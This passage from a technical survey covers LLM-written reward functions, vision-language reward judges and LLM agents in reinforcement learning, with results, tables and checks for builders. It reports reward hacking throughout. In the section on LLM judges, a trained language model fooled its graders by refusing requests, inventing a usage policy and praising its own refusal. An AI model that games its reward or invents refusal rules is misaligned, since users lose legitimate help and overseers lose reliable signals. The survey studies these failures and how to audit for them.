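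Most generated rewards lack this guarantee because the prompt asks for a reward function and the model writes a free-form sum of distances, milestones and penalties, whose terms need not cancel. If the agent can collect a bonus only once, it can't keep returning for more, but the bonus can still change which route earns the most reward. In Eureka, the generated code is also the entire reward, so there is no original reward whose best policy the code could preserve.

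*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that designers should either adopt the potential-based form or justify departing from it. Adopting it takes little work because the model writes Φ and a fixed piece of code computes *F*. The one good reason to depart from it is to change the best policy, which potential-based shaping cannot do. For example, the designer may want a smoother gait than the environment's reward requires.

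### Reward flooding and misread interfaces

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested generated rewards on DoorKey in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote functions that added bonuses to the environment's reward, and PPO trained agents with them for 3,000 episodes, over ten random seeds. The faulty functions mostly failed in one of two ways. In *reward flooding*, small bonuses at every step add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and its agent walked in circles, collected a high reward and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. In the second type of failure, Haiku's code used the interface incorrectly. For example, it treated MiniGrid's action numbers as directions, although action 0 means "turn left".

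To fix this, they treat reward design as debugging. After a trial run of 500 episodes, a program checks the mean reward and the success rate. If the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns of reward hacking. If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. Haiku receives the warning, the figures, its old code and a fixed list of common mistakes, and can revise the reward function up to three times.

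In one DoorKey run, Haiku's first reward function gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The agent's success rate in the trial run was 29%. Haiku then replaced the per-step bonus with rewards for exploring new areas, and the trial success rate rose to 67% and then 78%. The final version replaced the exploration bonuses with a penalty for standing still, and the fully trained agent reached a 99% success rate.

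Average success rates on four of the MiniGrid tasks were:

| Task | No shaping | Single attempt | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, every kind of shaping did worse than none. The gains on the first two are large, but they don't isolate the value of revision, because the single attempt came without the list of common mistakes. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested revision with and without the list on KeyCorridor. Revision with only the raw figures reached 11.5% success, and adding the list but no warnings raised this to 70.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the model in advance which mistakes are common.

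Their strictest test gave both conditions the full interface description, the same advice and the same first function, so that only revision differed:

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, single attempt | DoorKey-8×8, revised | KeyCorridor, single attempt | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

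None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. Five favour revision, so revision may bring a modest benefit that ten seeds are too few to detect. The diagnosis itself does not seem essential. With Haiku and the same number of model calls and episodes, a search that wrote two functions, kept the better one and revised it twice without warnings reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor.

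The results vary so much mainly because the reward functions differ. When Wang, Tang and colleagues trained agents on five DoorKey reward functions, using five seeds for each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an interval of 66% to 100%. Any procedure that discards bad functions should therefore help on this task.

The automatic warnings can also do harm. In a small test with three seeds, switching off the reward-hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The simulated running and hopping tasks have no success event, so the success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, training with the revised reward gave a return of 525, compared with 882 for the environment's own reward over the same number of episodes.

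### Replacing the task score with a rating

A success rate records only whether the agent reached the goal, not how. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a humanoid has to walk behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. The task score counted this as a success, so it gave the search no signal that the reward needed changing.

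RDA keeps most of Eureka's loop but replaces the score with ratings from a vision-language model, GPT-5. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward code with one component for each. After training, it rates each policy from 0 to 1 on every subtask, based on videos, and explains each rating. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average rating. GPT-5 then uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code. During training, code alone still computes the agent's rewards, unlike in methods where a model supplies them directly.

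In the package task, one policy leaned the robot's torso on the box, and GPT-5 gave it 0.5 for placing both hands on the box. The revised code measured the contact of each hand and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the smaller value, so pushing without both hands earned nothing for forward motion. The robot delivered the package reliably from an early round, while its rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy.

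Results on two sets of tasks show where the rating matters:

| Tasks | Measure | RDA | Eureka | Expert reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Follows the instruction | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success rate | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Follows the instruction | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success rate | 0.42 | slightly higher | 0.08 |

The two systems perform similarly on short tabletop tasks, probably because there are few ways to reach the goal while breaking the instruction. The figures for following the instruction need some caution because they are based on GPT-4.1's assessments of videos. RDA optimises for one vision-language model's assessments, and a related model then evaluates the outcome, so some of RDA's lead could reflect biases or errors that the two models share. Even so, any viewer can see the difference between throwing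 and pushing a package.

In an ablation on two tasks, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka that reused its best policy raised the instruction rating from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks then added little to the rating but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0. Lee and colleagues also report that video analysis did not fix a failure in a basketball task, where the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from exploring throws.

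### What a matched comparison found

Papers on new search methods often report large gains over Eureka. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides the writing of rewards among three prompts: one for finding new ideas, one for making cautious repairs and one for combining good functions. A pool keeps the five best functions found so far. On six robot tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 on a scale where the expert reward scores 1, against 1.46 for Eureka. However, much of the gap comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where R2E scores 8.1 because the expert reward does so badly. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 for R2E and 1.13 for Eureka.

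BIRD, from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, makes such comparisons fairer by running every method in the same code. It compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which evolves several groups of reward functions side by side, did best on three of the four task suites and came second to RDA on the other. No other method consistently beat the rest. The sixth method, CARD, used about a tenth of the training steps and did worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

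*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also reports tests of 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward;
- summarising the feedback before the model reads it;
- using task success as the score;
- showing the model the last four turns of the search.

Many of the more elaborate ideas, including several of the researchers' own, made little or no clear difference. Simple choices also combined well. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and arrived at ERA-U, which adds five choices. These include having the model explain its design before writing code, giving the judge numerical states as well as images, and keeping the current best reward until a new one beats it. ERA-S differs only in ranking candidates by the environment's own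 reward instead of the vision-language model's rating. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and the order was the same when the tasks used in development were excluded.

Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because later revisions mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. With a budget of 16 candidates, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten tasks whether it wrote them all at once or over several rounds. On the other three, which were harder, writing them all at once did worst. From the start, the generated rewards were much closer to the benchmark's own reward than random rewards were, but they generally came no closer over five rounds, and closeness did not predict the score.

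The researchers then checked whether high benchmark scores matched human judgment. Two of them rated 257 video clips on whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it moved as they would expect. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark on simple arm tasks (a rank correlation of 0.78) but poorly on assistive care (0.36) and humanoid tasks (0.26). Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. In one assistive task, a policy that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with over 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

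Two raters who are also authors cannot settle what counts as natural, and they agreed less on naturalness than on completion. But the extreme cases do not depend on fine judgements. The researchers also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much of the humanoid reward as the learned policies. The fault therefore lay in the benchmark's own reward, and potential-based shaping would have preserved that fault.

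A vision-language judge does not fully solve this problem. RDA's results were less consistent on the assistive and humanoid tasks, where success depends on quantities such as contact force that a video hardly shows. The judge was also least accurate on the policies with the highest scores, so its ratings become less useful as the search gets close to a good reward.

### Checks for a builder

The checks that take the least compute come before any training. BIRD checks that each function parses, has the right inputs, uses no forbidden commands and returns finite values for one step of the environment. A builder can then compute the reward for a few recorded episodes. CARD trains a policy only if the new reward ranks successful episodes above failed ones. Such a test needs hard examples to be useful. During the development of ERA-U, a similar check that compared an expert with a random policy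 rejected none of roughly 600 functions. For DoorKey, better examples would be an agent that finishes, one that keeps the key, one that opens and shuts the door repeatedly and one that walks in circles. If any of the last three earns a higher discounted return than the first, the function needs repair.

During training, the most informative plot shows true success against shaped reward at regular checkpoints. If both rise, the reward is working. If the reward rises while success stays flat, the agent is probably collecting bonuses without finishing the task. Plotting each reward component separately shows which bonus is responsible. If neither rises, the bonuses may be too small or too hard to reach. Fixed thresholds such as those of Wang, Tang and colleagues are a starting point, but a person should look at the curves before acting on a warning. For tasks without a success event, the builder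 has to choose another measure of the goal, such as distance travelled.

A fair baseline trains for as many episodes as the whole search used, including its trial runs. On the hopping task, that baseline beat the generated rewards. The builder should also compare revision with the best of several independent first attempts. On DoorKey, the best of three reached 92.3%, close to the 97.6% from revision. The builder should then retrain the chosen reward with new random seeds, because the highest of many scores is sometimes due to luck.

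The last checks concern the score itself. At least one measure should play no part in choosing the reward, and a person should watch videos of the highest-scoring policies as well as the failures. Scoring a few deliberately silly policies, like the one that hops backwards, can reveal whether the score is easy to cheat. For a robot that touches people, the builder should also record and limit contact force, since a policy can succeed at the task and look harmless on video while pressing far too hard.

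## Using the model as reward designer by having it score behaviour

Having a model score behaviour directly makes sense when no program has access to the underlying state or when success is easier to recognise than to define. In DoorKey, the simulator supplies the variables that reward code needs, so a few lines can test whether the agent holds the key. Cloth folding is harder to score in code when the only input is camera images, because the code would have to track many points on the cloth, with different points for each kind of fold. Most people could still see at a glance which of two cloths is closer to being folded. When a model does the scoring, however, the reward depends on a large network's judgement of situations that nobody has checked, and training pushes the agent towards whatever situations that network rates highly.

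### Asking for a score

The simplest method is to show the model a few frames of an episode and ask whether the agent did what the instruction required. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) builds a success detector of this kind from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. The detector receives five frames and returns 1 or 0, usually once per episode. Other systems use graded scores. *RoboReward* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a vision-language model to rate robot videos from 1 to 5.

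These answers can be *false positives*, which reward behaviour that did not achieve the goal, or *false negatives*, which withhold the reward from behaviour that did. *RoboReward* gives examples of both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, and 2 out of 5 to one that had pulled a drawer open.

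A stricter threshold removes some false positives. *VLAW* (2026), which improves a robot policy and a world model together, counts an episode as a success only if its reward model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled episodes, this produced far fewer false positives than accepting the model's yes-or-no answer.

### Comparing an image with a written goal

CLIP gives an image and its caption similar vectors, so the similarity between the current image and a written goal can serve as a reward. This similarity is usually measured as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Preference VLM* (2025) reports that this reward is often too coarse for robot manipulation. The score only partly tracked the robot's progress during an expert's episode.

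Most of an image has nothing to do with the goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore adds to the goal description a description of the scene in its default state. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", this is "a humanoid robot". The method projects the image's vector towards the line between the two descriptions' vectors, so that the reward depends more on the kneeling and less on the rest of the picture.

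Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, made the goal compete with other goals. They computed

$$p(l \mid o) = \frac{\exp(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau)}, \qquad r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(l \mid o) > \beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *f(o)* is the image's vector, *g(l)* is the vector of goal *l*, the sum runs over a fixed set of possible goals, τ sets how sharply the formula favours the best match, and β is the threshold. Suppose the goal is to open Gmail, the alternatives are the calculator and the clock, τ is 0.01 and β is 0.8. If the similarities are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, *p* is 0.88 and the agent earns 1. On a home screen that shows all three icons, the similarities might be 0.27, 0.27 and 0.26. Then *p* is 0.42 and the agent earns nothing, although the raw similarity to the goal fell by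 only 0.03.

The wording of the goal matters because CLIP learned from captions. On the phone tasks, Baumli and colleagues found that a description of the finished state ("Screenshot of … on Android") worked better than a command ("Open …").

### Learning a reward from preferences

A model can also compare two observations and pick the one closer to the goal. This doesn't require a consistent scale, which direct scores often lack. The system trains a small reward network to match many such choices, and the agent learns from that network's rewards.

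The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that observation A beats observation B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

and training minimises −log *P* for the option the annotator chose.

In one image from DoorKey, A, the agent holds the key and faces the door. In another, B, it stands in a corner with empty hands. An untrained reward network gives A 0.2 and B 0.5, so *P*(A ≻ B) = 1/(1 + e^0.3) = 0.43. The vision-language model prefers A, so the loss is −ln 0.43 = 0.85. If the two rewards could be adjusted directly, a gradient descent step of size 0.5 would raise A's reward and lower B's by 0.5 × (1 − 0.43) = 0.29, to 0.49 and 0.21. *P*(A ≻ B) would then rise to 0.57, and the loss would fall to 0.57.

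The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the fit. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and where episodes vary in length, a positive offset rewards the agent just for staying in the episode. The formula also tolerates random mistakes. If the annotator correctly prefers A in 70% of repeated queries, the best fit is a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which still ranks A higher. But if the annotator makes the same mistake every time, the network learns it as if it were correct.

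### RL-VLM-F: preferences between images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this method with only images and a one-sentence goal. The agent practises with the current reward network while the system stores images of what the agent does. At intervals, the system draws random pairs of these images and sends each pair to a vision-language model. In response to a first prompt, the model analyses how well each image meets the goal. In response to a second, it chooses between them based on that analysis. The system discards pairs without a clear difference, retrains the reward network and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience.

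The researchers tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. They used Gemini Pro to compare the images on every task except cloth folding, where it performed poorly and they used GPT-4V instead. RL-VLM-F beat every baseline on all seven tasks. One baseline, which based rewards on the similarity of CLIP vectors, solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. Another asked the same vision-language model for a score between 0 and 1. On the drawer task, most of these scores were probably 0, and the network trained on them predicted 0 everywhere, which gave the agent nothing to learn from.

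Labels from the benchmark's reward function did better than the model's labels only on cloth folding. On a task where the robot sweeps a cube into a hole, the model's labels did better. Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect the benchmark's reward function caused this, because it also rewards grasping the cube, which sweeping does not require.

The model's labels were right more often than wrong on every task, and most reliable when the two images showed clearly different amounts of progress. The reward is therefore least accurate between similar states, which may matter for tasks that end with a precise adjustment. The test conditions also helped, since the policy received the simulator's state variables and only the reward network worked from images. On the robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the arm transparent so that it would not hide the object.

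The same labelling works without interacting with the environment during training. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies it to a fixed set of recorded images, trains the reward network to convergence and then trains a policy on the recordings.

### Motif: preferences between captions

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied preferences to NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Between 10% and 20% of the game's screens carry a short message, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of these messages from recorded games, and a small network learned a reward from the model's choices. The language model did not run while the agent trained.

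They then adjusted the learned reward *r*:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} r / N^{k} & \text{if } r \ge \epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*N* is the number of times the message has already appeared in the episode, *k* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and the cut-off ε removes small, noisy rewards. An agent that repeatedly opened and shut a door would earn less each time, which discourages the toggling trick from DoorKey but doesn't rule it out.

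An agent trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards that come early. Llama 2 rated messages about opening doors highly because opening a door tends to lead to new areas, so the agent received rewards long before the game score increased. Adding one sentence to the prompt also changed how the agent played. Stating a preference for gold more than doubled the gold it collected, and stating a preference for combat raised its kills by 150%.

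The hardest task was to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward added to the game's, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a particular monster, eat the corpse and hallucinate. While hallucinating, it sometimes saw a nearby creature as the oracle, and the environment's check counted this as finding the oracle. The check was flawed, and the model's reward gave the agent the skill to exploit it. The agent trained only on the game's reward did not learn to do this. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, in which two rewards that each work acceptably alone can produce unwanted behaviour together.

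A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the score task. Small changes of wording can thus affect which of two strategies an agent finds, and testing on the score task alone would not have shown this.

### False positives and false negatives

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* whether false positives do more damage than false negatives. They fine-tuned CLIP to compare an agent's behaviour with a list of written instructions and used the similarity as an extra reward for PPO. They tested this in three environments with sparse rewards: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a MiniGrid task that requires touching objects in order, and Crafter, a survival game. The fine-tuned models gave high scores even when the behaviour was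 played backwards, the instructions had "do not" in front, or the sequence was only half finished.

One of their two reward models, Pixl2R, judges only the latest frame. Its scores, which combine success rates over many subtasks, were as follows (BiMI is the remedy described below):

| Reward added to the environment's own | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
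| Bonus for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three environments, the agent did worse with the model's reward than with no extra reward. In Crafter, the fixed instructions may have contributed to this, along with noise. They did not cover events such as a zombie attack, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions hindered the agent.

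One experiment separated the effects of missed and false rewards by replacing the vision-language model with an artificial one that read the game's internal state. One version failed to reward some of the correct subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 in wrong places. The false rewards did more harm than the missed ones. In a related test on the first three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a novelty bonus and no instruction rewards reached the exit in every run. Adding small rewards for coming near a subgoal cut this to 73%. When the agent could also collect rewards for later instructions before earlier ones, success fell to 17%, and the agent kept walking towards the exit door without the key.

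Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no instruction rewards as the extreme case of false negatives, and it beat both agents with false positives. That comparison depends on the novelty bonus, because missing rewards do little harm only if something else keeps the agent exploring. Plain PPO, which had neither the bonus nor instruction rewards, never reached the exit, while PPO with accurate instruction rewards always did.

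Their remedy, BiMI, gives a reward at most once per instruction, and only when the similarity passes a threshold calibrated on correct examples. It then subtracts the recent share of steps at which that instruction passed the threshold. An instruction that the model detects 30% of the time, whatever the agent does, therefore yields a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. The paper reports average improvements of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for the second reward model, but most of both improvements came from MiniGrid. In Crafter, BiMI lowered the scores, because survival requires repeating actions such as drinking and the subtraction penalises repetition. Adding BiMI to the novelty bonus brought a clear gain only in Montezuma's Revenge.

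### The nut that never reached the peg

A false-positive rate that looks small can still ruin training. In one task used by Gumbsch and colleagues, a simulated arm has to place a nut on a peg. When their success detector supplied the reward at every step, the agent's reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task. On clips from expert demonstrations, the detector had rewarded 5.3% of unfinished attempts and 0.6% of finished ones, so an agent could get more reward by stopping short of the peg than by reaching it.

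Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes only the instruction. It cuts three or more demonstrations into clips, each running from the start to a later frame, and a person or the simulator marks which clips show the finished task. A second vision-language model sees the detector's mistakes and rewrites the instruction, and the system keeps the new wording if it scores better on

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

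The small weight makes false positives count a hundred times as much as false negatives. It also lets an instruction that always leads to "no" score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so Gumbsch and colleagues run the search ten times from different starting points to avoid getting stuck on such an instruction.

For the nut task, the chosen instruction described the nut as a grey circular object, required it to rest on the peg with no visible gap, and specified what to ignore. False positives on the demonstrations fell to zero, and the detector accepted 14.9% of finished clips. On a can-moving task, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, and correct acceptances fell from 100% to 68.8%.

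With rewards only at the end of each episode, the new instructions raised success rates on four simulated tasks by up to 40%. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained on a hand-defined success test. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

The zero false positives were measured on the same demonstrations that guided the search. Those clips also show only correct attempts at various stages. The detector can learn from them that a nut in mid-air does not count, but none shows the robot putting the wrong object on the peg.

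### Why another study saw no reward hacking

Baumli and colleagues used only CLIP rewards to train agents on tasks such as finding and lifting objects in a virtual house and opening apps on an Android phone. The true reward rose along with the CLIP reward, and they saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Larger CLIP models gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

Several differences could account for the contrast with the nut task, though neither study varied them separately:

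- A single image usually settles whether Gmail is open. Whether a nut sits on a peg or just above it depends on a few pixels.
- Baumli and colleagues ended the episode at the first reward from the model, so a false positive paid once. In the nut example, the agent could collect one at every step.
- Their formula made each goal compete with others, so an image that vaguely resembled everything earned nothing.
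- The agents may not have found the weak points in the time available.

The last possibility has some support from a different setting. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trains language models on problems with checkable answers, with a judge model as the only source of reward. In one control run, the policy produced the relevant kind of misleading answer only five times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. A policy learns to exploit a judge's weakness only if it does so by chance often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour, which could happen with more training or a more exploratory agent.

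Baumli and colleagues also looked for a particular pattern, in which the true reward falls while the model's reward keeps rising, but reward hacking does not always produce this pattern.

### When success and failure rise together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a vision-language reward model for robotics. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of episodes in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points. On a physical robot, training with Robometer also improved success, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%.

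Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to score low. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

The explanation rests on a standard result. If training maximises reward while a penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, the best policy gives each behaviour τ a probability of

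$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a policy starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures, that these score 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20, and that λ is 0.5. The formula turns the shares into 28%, 21% and 51%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common although it scores below success, because it scores well above the failures it replaces.

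Luo and colleagues used this to predict results before training. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. Their fix redraws each video with all objects not mentioned in the instruction returned to their starting positions, so moving the wrong drawer earns no reward. With this fix, success rose by 14.1 points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose by 1.9 points. The fix needs no labels but does require a way to redraw the scene.

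### Judges for agents that are language models

When the agent is a language model, a second model often grades its answers, especially for tasks such as creative writing that have no automatic test. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, used these judges to train other language models and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

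Judges that gave a score straight away led to ordinary reward hacking, in which their scores kept rising while the strong model's scores began to fall. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the strong model also rated highly. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter model, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke and add an assessment praising its own refusal. This fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the judge of a public benchmark on which the trained model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

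The two kinds of judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on a fixed test set, so that test did not predict the difference in training. A stronger model also offers little protection if it misses the same problems as the first judge.

### Warning signs and audits

Some signs of trouble appear in the training logs:

- The model often gives its reward early in an episode, before the agent could have finished.
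- One instruction earns reward at most steps, whatever the agent does.
- The learned reward is nearly constant, as on RL-VLM-F's drawer task with direct scores.
- The agent's behaviour or answers become very similar across different tasks, as with the invented refusals.

The most useful audit comes before training. The builder runs the initial policy a few hundred times, sorts the failures by kind and compares each kind's average score with the scores of the behaviour it could replace. Any kind of failure that scores higher is likely to become more common. Luo and colleagues report that this check predicted correctly in all nine studies where they ran it. An overall accuracy figure can hide the problem, as it did for Robometer.

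The builder can also alter inputs whose correct score is obvious. Reversing a video, cutting off its ending or adding "do not" to the instruction should lower the score, and rephrasing the instruction should leave it unchanged. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) covers how vision-language reward models fail the rephrasing test. As with reward code, the test cases should include near misses, such as a DoorKey agent beside the locked door without the key.

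During training, someone has to check a sample of the rewarded behaviour by a method that does not involve the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* does this every ten steps. For each kind of exploit, it counts the answers that the judge accepts but a reliable check marks wrong, then subtracts the count from the start of training so that the judge's original mistakes are not counted as hacking. Where no automatic check exists, people have to label the sample. The sample should include the highest-scoring episodes, since BIRD found its visual judge least accurate on the best-scoring policies.

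## Using the model as decision-maker

In the roles described so far, a network trained on the task still chooses every action, and the language model influences it only through observations or rewards. As a decision-maker, the language model influences the choice of action directly. This can shorten the search for a first success, which is the hard part of DoorKey, because a model that associates keys with opening doors can send the agent to the key at once. But a mistake by the model can also directly cause a wrong move.

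A mistake by the model does more damage when the model has more control. The model can pick every action, propose actions that another network checks, advise a student agent during training, or give hints that the agent may ignore. It can also write the entire policy as a program, which then runs without calling the model.

### Picking every action

The simplest design gives the model a prompt that describes the situation, lists the possible actions and asks it to choose one. This needs no training, but the model can learn from experience only while that experience stays in the prompt. Learning that lasts longer requires changing the model's weights.

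GLAM is an early system that changes them. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to fine-tune Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, on a text version of BabyAI. GLAM does not let the model write freely. It computes the probability that the model would write each action's name after the prompt *p*, and then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1:

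$$\pi(a_i \mid p) = \frac{\prod_j P(w_{ij} \mid p, w_{i,<j})}{\sum_k \prod_j P(w_{kj} \mid p, w_{k,<j})}$$

Here *w_ij* is the *j*-th token in the name of action *i*. Suppose a DoorKey agent faces the locked door with the key in hand, and the model gives "go forward" a probability of 0.40, "toggle" 0.30 and "pick up" 0.10. If these are the only actions allowed, the policy goes forward 50% of the time, toggles 37.5% and tries to pick something up 12.5%. PPO then adjusts the model's weights, making toggling more likely once it turns out better than expected. The formula is slightly biased against long action names, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

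Flan-T5 did poorly on these tasks before fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, it needed far fewer steps than a PPO agent that received symbolic observations and had no pretraining.

Newer systems let the model reason in text before it acts. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 models on tic-tac-toe and on bandit problems, which are repeated choices among options with unknown average payoffs. When the reward was good, the training reinforced both the reasoning and the action. The models explored more and played better as a result, though they still explored less than they should have. In a comparison that predates the current models, Klissarov and colleagues found that having the model choose actions directly was less effective than having it supply rewards.

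### Direct play in late 2026

Prompted models have improved very quickly at unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. On each turn the player receives a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, so a model can't rely on the associations that help it in DoorKey. They also checked that a million steps of random play do not complete any level after the tutorial. An algorithm that starts from random actions would therefore have almost no successes to learn from.

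The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

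The 100% comes from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the version released in September, explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

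For that earlier version, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With preserved memory and the reasoning setting at "none", the model did far better than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The standard score is better for comparing models, but someone building an agent can switch the memory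 features on and should expect results closer to the adapted score.

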